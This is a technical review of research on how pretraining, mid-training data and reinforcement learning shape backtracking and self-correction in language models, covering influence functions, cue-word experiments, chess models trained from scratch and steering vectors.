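Their examples also differ from self-correction in that one person makes the mistake and another finds it. On Stack Exchange, for example, a user calculates a coin-flipping probability and asks whether it is correct, and another user replies that the first has probably swapped the probabilities of heads and tails. A model that learned from such threads would get more practice at correcting other people's errors than its own. This would fit Tsui's finding that models correct an error far more often in a user's message than in their own reply, although the fine-tuning of Tsui's models could also explain this.

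A pattern can be present in the corpus without the model having learned it from there. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which documents had actually affected a model's answers. An exact test would remove one document, retrain the model and measure the change in an answer's probability. Since nobody can do this for millions of documents, they used an approximation known as an influence function:

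influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the loss on the document. The last term, ∇L, gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights. H describes the curvature of the total training loss and determines how far the weights would move. The first term, ∇f, converts that movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. A score of 0.1 means the document makes the answer about 1.1 times as probable.

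Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions required short calculations, such as evaluating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation.

In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced one reasoning question tended to influence others of the same type. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, but they almost never contained the answer to a reasoning question. The documents that influenced reasoning questions often explained a method or showed it in code. The models had apparently learned procedures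 that they could apply to new numbers, instead of looking up stored answers.

This makes it plausible that a model could pick up backtracking from pretraining documents in the same way, but Ruis and colleagues did not test that. They chose tasks that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the models had little need to backtrack, and they found shared influence only between problems of the same type. Researchers could use the same method to rank documents by their influence on a sentence such as "Wait, that can't be right".

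### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Training data can also determine which words lead a model into careful reasoning. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang and colleagues nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by making every answer begin with the same two tokens. The first was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". To find this opening, they tested 20 that the model was already likely to write, sampling 16 answers to each of 30 training problems with each opening. They chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most, without looking at the correct answers.

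Even when the model chose its own opening, its accuracy varied greatly with the choice.

| How the answer began | Share of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop and single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

The overall accuracy is the weighted average, 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6, or 41.5%. Training could therefore raise accuracy a lot by making the first opening more common, even if the model got no better at continuing from it. In Wang and colleagues' own run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models' predictions differed most at the first two positions and largely agreed after that.

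The researchers also let one model write the opening and the other continue.

| Model that wrote the opening | Model that wrote the rest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | Trained | 43.7% |
| Trained | Base | 77.7% |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1% |

On this test, nearly all of the gain came from the opening of the solution. The base model could already write the rest about as well as the trained model.

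The opening also made phrases associated with self-correction, such as "wait", "hold on" or "hmm", more common, though counting them doesn't measure how often the models fixed mistakes. The share of Olmo-3-7B's answers with such phrases rose from 48% to nearly 100%, about the same as after reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-14B, where the best opening was "Alright,", they appeared in 1% of ordinary answers, 45% of answers with the opening and 36% of answers after reinforcement learning. A researcher who sampled this base model in the usual way could easily have concluded that it does not backtrack.

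Longer answers alone do not explain the gain in accuracy. With the opening, Olmo-3-7B's answers grew from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but with some other openings the answers were about twice as long as that and less accurate than the model's ordinary answers.

On harder problems, reinforcement learning did more than change the opening.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With the two-token opening | After reinforcement learning |
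|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |

On AIME 2024, the opening accounts for only about half of the improvement. The trained model in this table is the version the Allen Institute for AI released. Wang and colleagues' own 300-step run on Qwen3-14B reached 26.6% on AIME 2024, less than the 30.0% the base model reached with its opening.

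In their run on Olmo-3-32B, the trained model scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training, but 54.3% with a differently worded one. Adding the opening to the second prompt raised its score to 92.4%, and the base model reached 91.5% with almost the same opening. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model to start well mainly when given the training prompt.

### Making "chicken" a cue for reasoning

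In Olmo-3's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces began with "Okay". To test whether this explained the word's effect, Wang and colleagues repeated mid-training from the same checkpoint on three versions of a 10-billion-token dataset, with the documents in the same order. The first version was the original. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. The third made the same replacement, but also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers.

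| Training data | MATH-500, no fixed opening | Opening with "Okay" | Opening with "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| "Okay" also used to label short questions | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

After training on the original data, a model that had to start with "Chicken" ignored a factorisation problem and invented one about chicken nuggets. After training on the data with the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. In ordinary sentences, it still used the word for a bird or for food. After training on the third dataset, the model followed "Okay" with an unrelated short question and answer.

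The effect also held in a full 100-billion-token run, where accuracy with "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% without the edit. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on another open model, SmolLM3-3B. Reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of its training tokens, but the replacement raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. When they increased the share of traces to 10%, the replacement raised accuracy from 1.4% to 25.8%.

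They also changed "step by step" to "duck duck goose" in Olmo's training data. With the prompt "Think duck duck goose", the edited model scored 16.5% on MATH-500, compared with 6.4% before the edit. It scored 14.9% with "Think step by step". A phrase can therefore work as an instruction to reason because of the text that followed it in training, regardless of the phrase's meaning.

These edits are strong evidence that mid-training data can determine which words set off careful reasoning, but weaker evidence about where the reasoning came from, because the traces stayed in the data with a different opening word. "Okay" also kept working after it was removed from the mid-training text, although the model had almost stopped writing it on its own. Wang and colleagues found that the word already raised accuracy before mid-training, and that its advantage grew afterward. Before mid-training, the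 model typically continued "Okay" with "so I'm not sure", and afterward with "let's see". Ordinary pretraining text had probably already linked the word with thinking aloud. To measure how much the traces added to the model's backtracking, a researcher would have to delete them, repeat mid-training and run the same reinforcement learning.

Accuracy without a fixed opening also rose after the edits, from 13.8% to 23.3% and 26.7%. Wang and colleagues did not establish why. This rise is too small to account for the change in "Chicken", but it shows that the edits had other effects.

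Wang and colleagues found no opening that improved Llama-3.1-8B's score. With their usual prompt, the grading program could not extract a final result from 94% of the model's answers. When they added four worked examples to the prompt, the model scored 18.7%, and every opening they tried lowered that score. They connect this with earlier reports, including *OctoThinker* (2025), that Llama models gain little from reinforcement learning but gain more after further training on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes full solutions by default, gained only two or three points from the best openings.

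Wang and colleagues also caution that they studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and that training in several stages may add abilities that no opening can bring out. Both models whose data they edited were trained partly on synthetic traces, which repeatedly pair the same few openings with long reasoning. The effect may therefore be weaker in models trained without such traces.

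### Why a base model is no longer a clean baseline

The traces in Olmo-3's mid-training data came from other models, including Google's Gemini and QwQ, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. If Olmo-3 backtracks before its own reinforcement learning, it may be imitating behaviour that became common in another model during reinforcement learning.

When a mid-trained base model catches up with its RL-trained version over many samples, the result shows that reinforcement learning added little to pretraining and mid-training combined, but not how much came from pretraining alone. Similarly, a mid-trained model that becomes a good reasoner after training on 1,000 worked examples may have learned most of the behaviour from the much larger set of traces it had already seen.

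Even a small proportion of traces can affect a model's behavior. In Wang and colleagues' SmolLM3 experiment, traces made up 0.55% of 2 billion tokens, or about 11 million, and this made "Chicken" a partly effective cue. A developer could accurately describe such a dataset as almost entirely ordinary text, code and mathematics.

Older models are less exposed to the problem. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B came out in September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1, so copied traces from reasoning models are unlikely to have affected Gandhi and colleagues' comparison. The tests of OLMo-2 with planted errors used only checkpoints from before mid-training. The training data for these models may still include ordinary solutions written by earlier language models, as DeepSeek's did.

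For newer models, researchers can run the same tests on a checkpoint saved before mid-training, as Wang and colleagues did with Olmo-3, but only if the developer releases one. Alibaba has not published Qwen3's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether "Alright," works in Qwen3-14B because of human writing, synthetic traces or both. Even an early checkpoint may have learned from reasoning traces if its training data includes web pages from 2025 or later, since people post the output of reasoning models online.

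## Small models trained from scratch on known data

Researchers can rarely say that a behaviour was missing from the training data of someone else's base model. Training a small model from scratch removes this uncertainty, because they choose the whole corpus and can search it. If the corpus contains no examples of backtracking and the model later backtracks, then either a later stage of training taught it to do so or the model built the behaviour from other things it had learned.

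These models are less realistic than general-purpose language models. Most have between a few million and about a billion parameters, and they play chess, solve puzzles or do school arithmetic. Some researchers compromise by teaching an existing language model an invented task. The task is almost certainly new to the model, but the model's general habits may still come from pretraining.

### Chess models that learned to search by imitation

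Shen and colleagues chose chess because they could afford to run every stage of training many times, and because a chess engine can check each move. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, in the usual order:

1. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the moves of human games from the website Lichess. The corpus holds 54 billion tokens, with four tokens per move and no words.
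2. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned from 33,000 chess puzzles, each with a reasoning trace and a solution.
3. In reinforcement learning, they worked on 62,300 puzzles and earned a reward only if every move of the solution was right.

A game record lists only the moves the players made, so the pretraining data contain no example of a player considering a move and dropping it. Shen and colleagues introduced search in the second stage. For each puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposed eight first moves and played out several continuations from each. The researchers merged continuations that began with the same moves into a tree, then wrote out the tree one branch at a time, with a separator between branches. Each branch starts from the puzzle's starting position. After the last branch, the text gives the best continuation as the answer.

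The chess models therefore learned to backtrack from demonstrations. The experiment can show how reinforcement learning affects a search procedure that a model has just learned, but not whether reinforcement learning can produce search without demonstrations.

The demonstrations also mattered in a chess experiment with an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned it either to name the best move at once or to write out the best line of play. After reinforcement learning, both versions played about equally well, but only the model trained on lines of play wrote reasoning that matched the move it chose. Fine-tuning on a tree search written out in words, including rejected branches, made the results worse. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest these texts contained too much repetitive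 wording and too few moves.

### How pretraining affects the gain from reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from 36 starting points, which differed in size (20 to 680 million parameters) and in the amount of pretraining. One formula described the results well:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here R is the share of medium-to-hard puzzles that a model solves in one attempt, L is its pretraining loss, N is its number of parameters and T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on. C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a reference amount of 10²⁰ operations.

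The first term, f(L), is the score at the reference amount. With the fitted values, it equals 0.031 + 129.85 × exp(−12.85 × L), so a model with a loss of 0.50 would solve about 24% of the puzzles and one with a loss of 0.45 about 43%. The second term adds the same gain, g, for every tenfold increase in computation. This gain depends mostly on pretraining. In the researchers' refits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

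Predicting each run from the others gave a typical error of about 2 points, and predicting all runs of the largest size from the smaller ones gave an error of about 5 points. The straight line can only hold over a limited range, since no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles.

Pretraining loss predicted the scores more closely after a lot of reinforcement learning than before it, so reinforcement learning did not level out the differences that pretraining had created. This supports the view that pretraining largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve, but the formula does not show how. A model with a lower loss is probably better at chess in most respects. It might gain more from reinforcement learning because it already gives good moves some probability, or because it has more skills to combine.

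The formula also helps show how much of their computing power developers should spend on reinforcement learning. As the total budget grew, the best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

### What happened to individual moves

To see what reinforcement learning changed, Shen and colleagues examined one model with 50 million parameters. They sampled 128 reasoning traces per puzzle and estimated the probability of every legal move before and after training. They highlight three kinds of change:

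- Amplification: the correct move was already among the model's three most likely moves and became more likely.
- Discovery: the correct move started outside the top three with a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- Strengthening a wrong move: the correct move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model had liked best became more likely.

On easy puzzles, amplification was the most common of the three. On harder puzzles, discovery and the strengthening of wrong moves became more frequent. On one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. Reinforcement learning then made the right move the most likely, though a different wrong move kept a good deal of probability.

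Shen and colleagues describe the discovered moves as nearly absent before reinforcement learning, but the 5% threshold is high for that description. Training sampled eight attempts per puzzle, and a move with a probability of 4% appears in at least one of eight attempts 28% of the time. Most solutions need several correct moves, so the model would earn a reward less often than that. Still, reinforcement learning could have amplified many moves that the model already tried occasionally. A count of the correct moves that started with a probability of, say, one in 100,000 would be stronger evidence of something new.

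The mixture of changes also explains why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose. The table uses invented probabilities for four one-move puzzles.

| Change | Chance per attempt, before and after | Pass@16, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 30% → 80% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Discovery | 3% → 30% | 39% → 99.7% |
| Strengthening a wrong move | 3% → 0.5% | 39% → 8% |
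| Strengthening a wrong move | 3% → 0.5% | 39% → 8% |
| Average | 10% → 28% | 54% → 54% |

Amplification raises pass@1 a lot but barely changes pass@16, because 16 attempts were already enough. The two puzzles that became harder to solve then cancel out the gain from the discovered move.

Karan and Du sharpened a base model's answers by raising their probabilities to a power. Shen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) does the same to the probabilities of chess moves. After 750 RL steps, the best single exponent was 1.35, but applying it to the fine-tuned model's move probabilities removed only 17% of their difference from the RL-trained model's. RL sharpened the distribution on average, but by very different amounts in different positions.

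The written searches also changed in the two models the researchers compared, which had 20 and 50 million parameters. The searches covered more alternatives but extended no further ahead. The moves in them improved, and the correct move appeared more often. However, the models seldom wrote out a correct line even four half-moves long (a half-move is one player's turn).

The demonstrations finish each branch before starting the next. Reinforcement learning also made the models depart further from this order and return more often to lines they had already left, strengthening a habit that nobody had deliberately taught. The habit is not necessarily useful. In one trace shown in the paper, the model lists the same checkmating move as a separate branch three times.

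### One style out of several

The chess models had only one way of writing out their reasoning, but Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models on several and tracked which one remained after reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on open collections of mathematical text and code, and added worked solutions from up to three datasets. TinyGSM contains short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1 contains code in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. Each dataset has recognisable features, so the researchers could tell which one an answer resembled. They then applied reinforcement learning on the GSM8K school maths problems.

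| Model size | Solutions in the pretraining data | Style before reinforcement learning | Style afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | all three datasets | mixed | TinyGSM |
| 1 billion | all three datasets | mixed, ordinary language least common | ordinary language |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, plus OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, plus OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 8 times | similar | OpenMathInstruct1 |

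In the first case, the model switched to a single style within one pass through the training problems, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end.

The style that became dominant was usually the one that had been most accurate before reinforcement learning. In the last row, however, the less accurate style became dominant, and the model ended up worse than the one in the row above. The billion-parameter model ended up answering in ordinary language even though its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify a habit even when a better one is available.

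The results in the table are strong evidence for amplification, since every style came from a known part of the pretraining data. But none of the three datasets was built to demonstrate backtracking, and the researchers did not measure it. If backtracking is another style learned in pretraining, the same process could spread it to nearly all answers or almost eliminate it.

Reinforcement learning also did more than select a style, since a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone still improved. The billion-parameter model in the table rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, although its reinforcement learning used only the easier GSM8K problems.

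The loss of variety depends partly on the training method. When Zhao and colleagues increased the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, pass@64 held steady and pass@1 was about the same. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on reasoning puzzles and kept mixing worked solutions into the reinforcement learning stage. For the same total computation, this achieved higher pass@1 and pass@16 than running the stages one after another.

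### Combining known skills

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new comes from a task that Yuan and colleagues invented. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters, with meaningless names such as "func_16". They did not control the pretraining of their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but pretraining could not have taught it what these functions do.

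In the first stage, the model saw each function's definition and wrote out solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant. In the second stage, they trained it in different ways and tested it on combinations of functions it had learned in the first stage but not practised in the second.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
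|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The gain also grew with repeated sampling. On problems with five functions, a trained model led the starting model by about 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that on ordinary maths problems, by contrast, base models caught up as the number of attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues think this is because base models can already solve most of those problems with enough attempts, so reinforcement learning on them provides little incentive to learn a new skill.

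The skill also carried over to Countdown. After reinforcement learning on strings alone, a model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 35% of the three-number puzzles, up from about 17%, while a model without those basics failed completely.

It is less certain that combining functions was new to the model. Llama's pretraining data included code, where one function is often applied to the result of another. After the first stage, the model's most common failure was to ignore the combination, for example by evaluating only one function. Fine-tuning on single functions may have taught it to expect only one, in which case reinforcement learning partly restored an older skill. Researchers could test this by giving the original Llama the function definitions and asking it to evaluate combinations.

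*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem because its model learned only from chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps that the researchers generated. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Training on the model's own correct answers helped at first and then stalled, much as it had for Llama.

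In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model was fine-tuned to evaluate and invert functions in a finite number system, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five such tasks. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these longer chains if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if the data had included no chains. The paper describes the lack of improvement as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

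The two results may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with chains of two, which their model sometimes got right. A model that starts with chains of three to five may almost never earn a reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Training first on worked examples of combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

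Training a model on skills separately is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at individual maths skills, but they seldom solved problems that needed two of these skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills helps less with combined tasks.

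How well a model learns to combine skills also depends on the structure of the combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) breaks Countdown solutions into trees of smaller calculations. With reinforcement learning, models learned to handle more numbers and tree shapes they had not practised. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) first and stayed weak on expressions that branch to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). This weakness may be a failure of planning, since a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the first number and operation before it has worked out the rest.

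### Problems that a model never solved at first

If a model never gets a problem right, a right-or-wrong reward gives it nothing to learn from. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way around this using Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and new families of puzzles, so that no model could have seen the solutions. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another finished language model.

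The model failed all 100 test puzzles from one family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. The researchers then gave credit for the share of test cases that a program passed, but training on this reward alone also stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. When they continued from that point and rewarded only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family.

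The ability may have built up gradually, even though the jump looks sudden. Each training step used 768 answers, so the plateau covered about 346,000. If only one answer in 1,000 had been completely right, training would have had almost 350 correct answers to reinforce.

The result still challenges the claim that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model. Before training, the model had failed 12,800 times in a row, which puts its average success rate below roughly one in 4,000. By the end it succeeded nearly every time, without any worked solutions to copy. The partial rewards added information, though, because they indicated which incomplete programs were closer to working.

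On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. Training on a related family could replace partial credit, but only if it required similar reasoning. Training on colour-pattern puzzles helped with other pattern puzzles, but training on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not. Sun and colleagues also tried showing the model which test cases its program had failed and letting it continue. The jump in performance came earlier, but training was less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution despite the feedback, so it had learned to solve the puzzles without reliably learning to correct itself.

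In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems and controlled how many operations each problem needed. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL training problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. On problems that pretraining already covered well, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128. The models could also transfer a skill to a different kind of story, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of that kind.

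On this account, Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues reached different conclusions largely because their test problems differed in how far they went beyond what their models had already learned.

### Corrections in the pretraining data

Most of these experiments concern skills such as arithmetic or applying functions, but Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied self-correction directly in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*. They pretrained small models on synthetic school maths problems. They inserted false steps into some of the solutions, such as starting to calculate a quantity before the necessary values were known. Each false step was immediately followed by a marker for going back, then the correct step.

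Models pretrained on text with these mistakes and corrections solved more problems than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. They did not need a second prompt or outside feedback. They also did not make many more mistakes of their own, even though their training data contained many.

The timing of the corrections made a big difference. A model pretrained on error-free solutions did not learn to correct itself well when it saw corrections only during a light form of fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Fine-tuning all the weights on much more data could work, but that amounts to further pretraining.

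This seems to conflict with other studies, which taught self-correction with few examples. Gandhi and colleagues needed only 1,000 to prime Llama, and Tsui needed about 5,300 to reduce a model's blind spot. One explanation is that Llama had already partly learned self-correction from pretraining text in which people correct themselves, while the model trained on error-free solutions had not. If so, this would be some of the best evidence that self-correction originates in pretraining. But the Llama models were also far larger, and larger models may learn new habits from fewer examples.

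Learning to backtrack does not always help a model. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. Some models learned from complete searches, including dead ends and backtracking, and others only from correct solutions. The researchers gave both kinds the same amount of computation at test time. The backtracking models used it for one long search, while the direct models made several independent attempts, of which only the best counted.

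The direct models did better on Countdown and the backtracking models did better on Sudoku. The researchers say backtracking can hurt because the model copies the search strategy in its training data, even if a better one exists, and because writing out every step discourages it from doing part of the work internally. After reinforcement learning, the backtracking models improved considerably, while the direct models made limited and mixed gains. Reinforcement learning apparently helped the backtracking models use strategies other than the one they had copied, but they had already learned to backtrack from the earlier data.

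### From toy tasks to large models

Shen and colleagues warn against applying the numbers from their chess experiments to language models. Chess has a tiny vocabulary, answers can be checked exactly, and reasoning about it requires no knowledge of the world. The puzzles they used also have only one right answer each. In their fit, pretraining loss fell much faster with additional tokens than it does for language.

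Another experiment tested whether the pattern found in chess also holds in mathematics, using a language model with about 1 billion parameters pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Fourteen checkpoints from the run were each fine-tuned on worked maths solutions and then trained with the same reinforcement learning. As in chess, checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those with more pretraining also improved faster.

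This check covers only the scaling pattern. The researchers did not repeat the analysis of individual moves, which would be much harder in language because the same step can be worded in many ways. So it is unknown whether amplification, discovery and the strengthening of wrong answers occur in similar proportions when a model reasons in words.

The maths model also gives less clear evidence than the chess models of where these behaviours come from. About 30% of its pretraining text came from the corpus used in OLMo-3's mid-training, so it may have learned from synthetic reasoning traces before fine-tuning began.

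Model size could also change the conclusions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters learned from the same data, yet reinforcement learning pushed one towards code and the other towards ordinary language. A small model may fail to develop a form of self-correction that a much larger one would develop from the same text. These experiments therefore provide stronger evidence of what can happen, such as a new combination of skills arising without demonstrations, than of what larger models cannot do.

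## What the network's internal activity shows about backtracking

A base model that never writes "wait" may still have internal signals that distinguish sound from faulty reasoning. Researchers look for these signals by recording the model's activity while it processes text, then altering that activity to see how the output changes.

### Directions and steering vectors

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 4,096 dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change, such as raising the first number by 2 while lowering the third by 1. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that some concepts and behaviours correspond to directions, so that moving an activation further along a behaviour's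 direction makes that behaviour more likely.

The simplest way to find a direction for backtracking is to average the activations just before the model backtracks and subtract the average activation over all the text. The result is a steering vector. This invented example uses vectors of three numbers instead of 4,096.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before backtracking | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
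| Average over all text | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Steering vector (the difference) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| One activation while the model writes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The same activation plus twice the vector | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The difference shows only that the network's activity changes before it backtracks, and that change could be a side effect. Adding the vector while the model writes tests whether the change can cause backtracking, and subtracting it tests whether backtracking depends on it. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) tested both on 50 new tasks, using models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. Adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Tsui used the same kind of vector to make a model treat its own error more like a user's error.

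### A vector from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction in a model that had not yet learned to reason at length. Their paper, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on R1's reasoning.

The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where that model backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on these solutions and recorded their activations. The most effective vectors came from layer 10 of 32, at positions about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence. This window usually includes the start of the previous sentence, so the vectors reflect activity well before the model writes "Wait".

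| Model whose activations supplied the vector | Effect on the reasoning model | Effect on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | more backtracking | no backtracking |
| Reasoning model | more backtracking | no backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. A score of 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction, and two random directions in so many dimensions would score close to 0. Some similarity is expected, though, because the reasoning model started from the base model's weights and both models read the same text.

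Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, but that the model learns to act on it only during fine-tuning. This is consistent with Sea AI Lab's finding that, among the model families it tested, only Llama 3 had base models that wrote no reflective phrases.

The researchers tested two simpler explanations. One was that any disturbance makes the reasoning model hesitate. Adding the average activation, adding random noise, enlarging the existing activations, and steering with vectors for deduction or for setting up the problem all had much less effect than the backtracking vector, although random noise did make "wait" somewhat more common. The other was that the vector directly raises the probability of words such as "wait". The researchers calculated which words the base model's layer-10 vector would promote if the network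 converted it straight into output, and found that it did not noticeably promote "wait" or "but". Later layers therefore have to turn the signal into backtracking.

The measure of backtracking, the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", was cruder than the controls. GPT-4o judged 63% of the sentences flagged by keyword to be backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest strength in this check. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of flagged sentences to be real backtracking. They did not test whether the extra backtracking corrected any mistakes.

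It is also unclear what the vector represents. Ward and colleagues write in their summary that they tried to find out whether it represents something like uncertainty, but got no conclusive result. The vector is active through much of the reasoning model's text, including places where the model does not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the vector is inactive. They suspect it is one of several signals that act together. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) supports this suspicion. It used the same two models and identified a small set of internal features that make "wait" more or less likely. Changing these features led to different behaviours, including starting again, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

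The reasoning model learned to backtrack by imitating R1, so these results concern supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning might use the same signal, but comparing these two models cannot show that it does.

### Steering a base model through a whole solution

A steered base model can get more problems right if a trained model helps it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which the base model writes and a trained model decides when to steer it. They revised the method in July 2026, and it now works roughly like this:

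1. A small network sorts the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories according to its activations. Typical categories are recalling a formula, doing arithmetic and breaking a problem into parts.
2. The base model reads the trained model's solutions. The researchers mark the tokens where its own first choice would have been different.
3. For each category, they train a vector that makes the trained model's token more probable when they add it to the base model's activations. The base model's weights stay fixed.
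4. The base model then solves new problems. The trained model reads along and determines where to add a vector and which one.

The researchers optimise these vectors to reproduce the trained model's text, rather than computing them as differences of means, so the vectors can carry more information than Ward and colleagues' vector.

The main measure is the share of the gap recovered:

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

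In the October 2025 version, the best result came from a hybrid of the base model Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. On MATH-500, the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%. The hybrid recovered 21 points of the 23-point gap, or 91%, with steering at 12% of tokens. In the revised version, hybrids with QwQ recover much less of the gap, and the best results come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of zero-RL models.

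| Trained model in the hybrid | Share of the gap recovered | Share of tokens steered |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | about 76% | 5–12% |
| Models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | about 11% | 12–24% |
| QwQ-32B (both kinds of training) | 14–29% | 22–29% |

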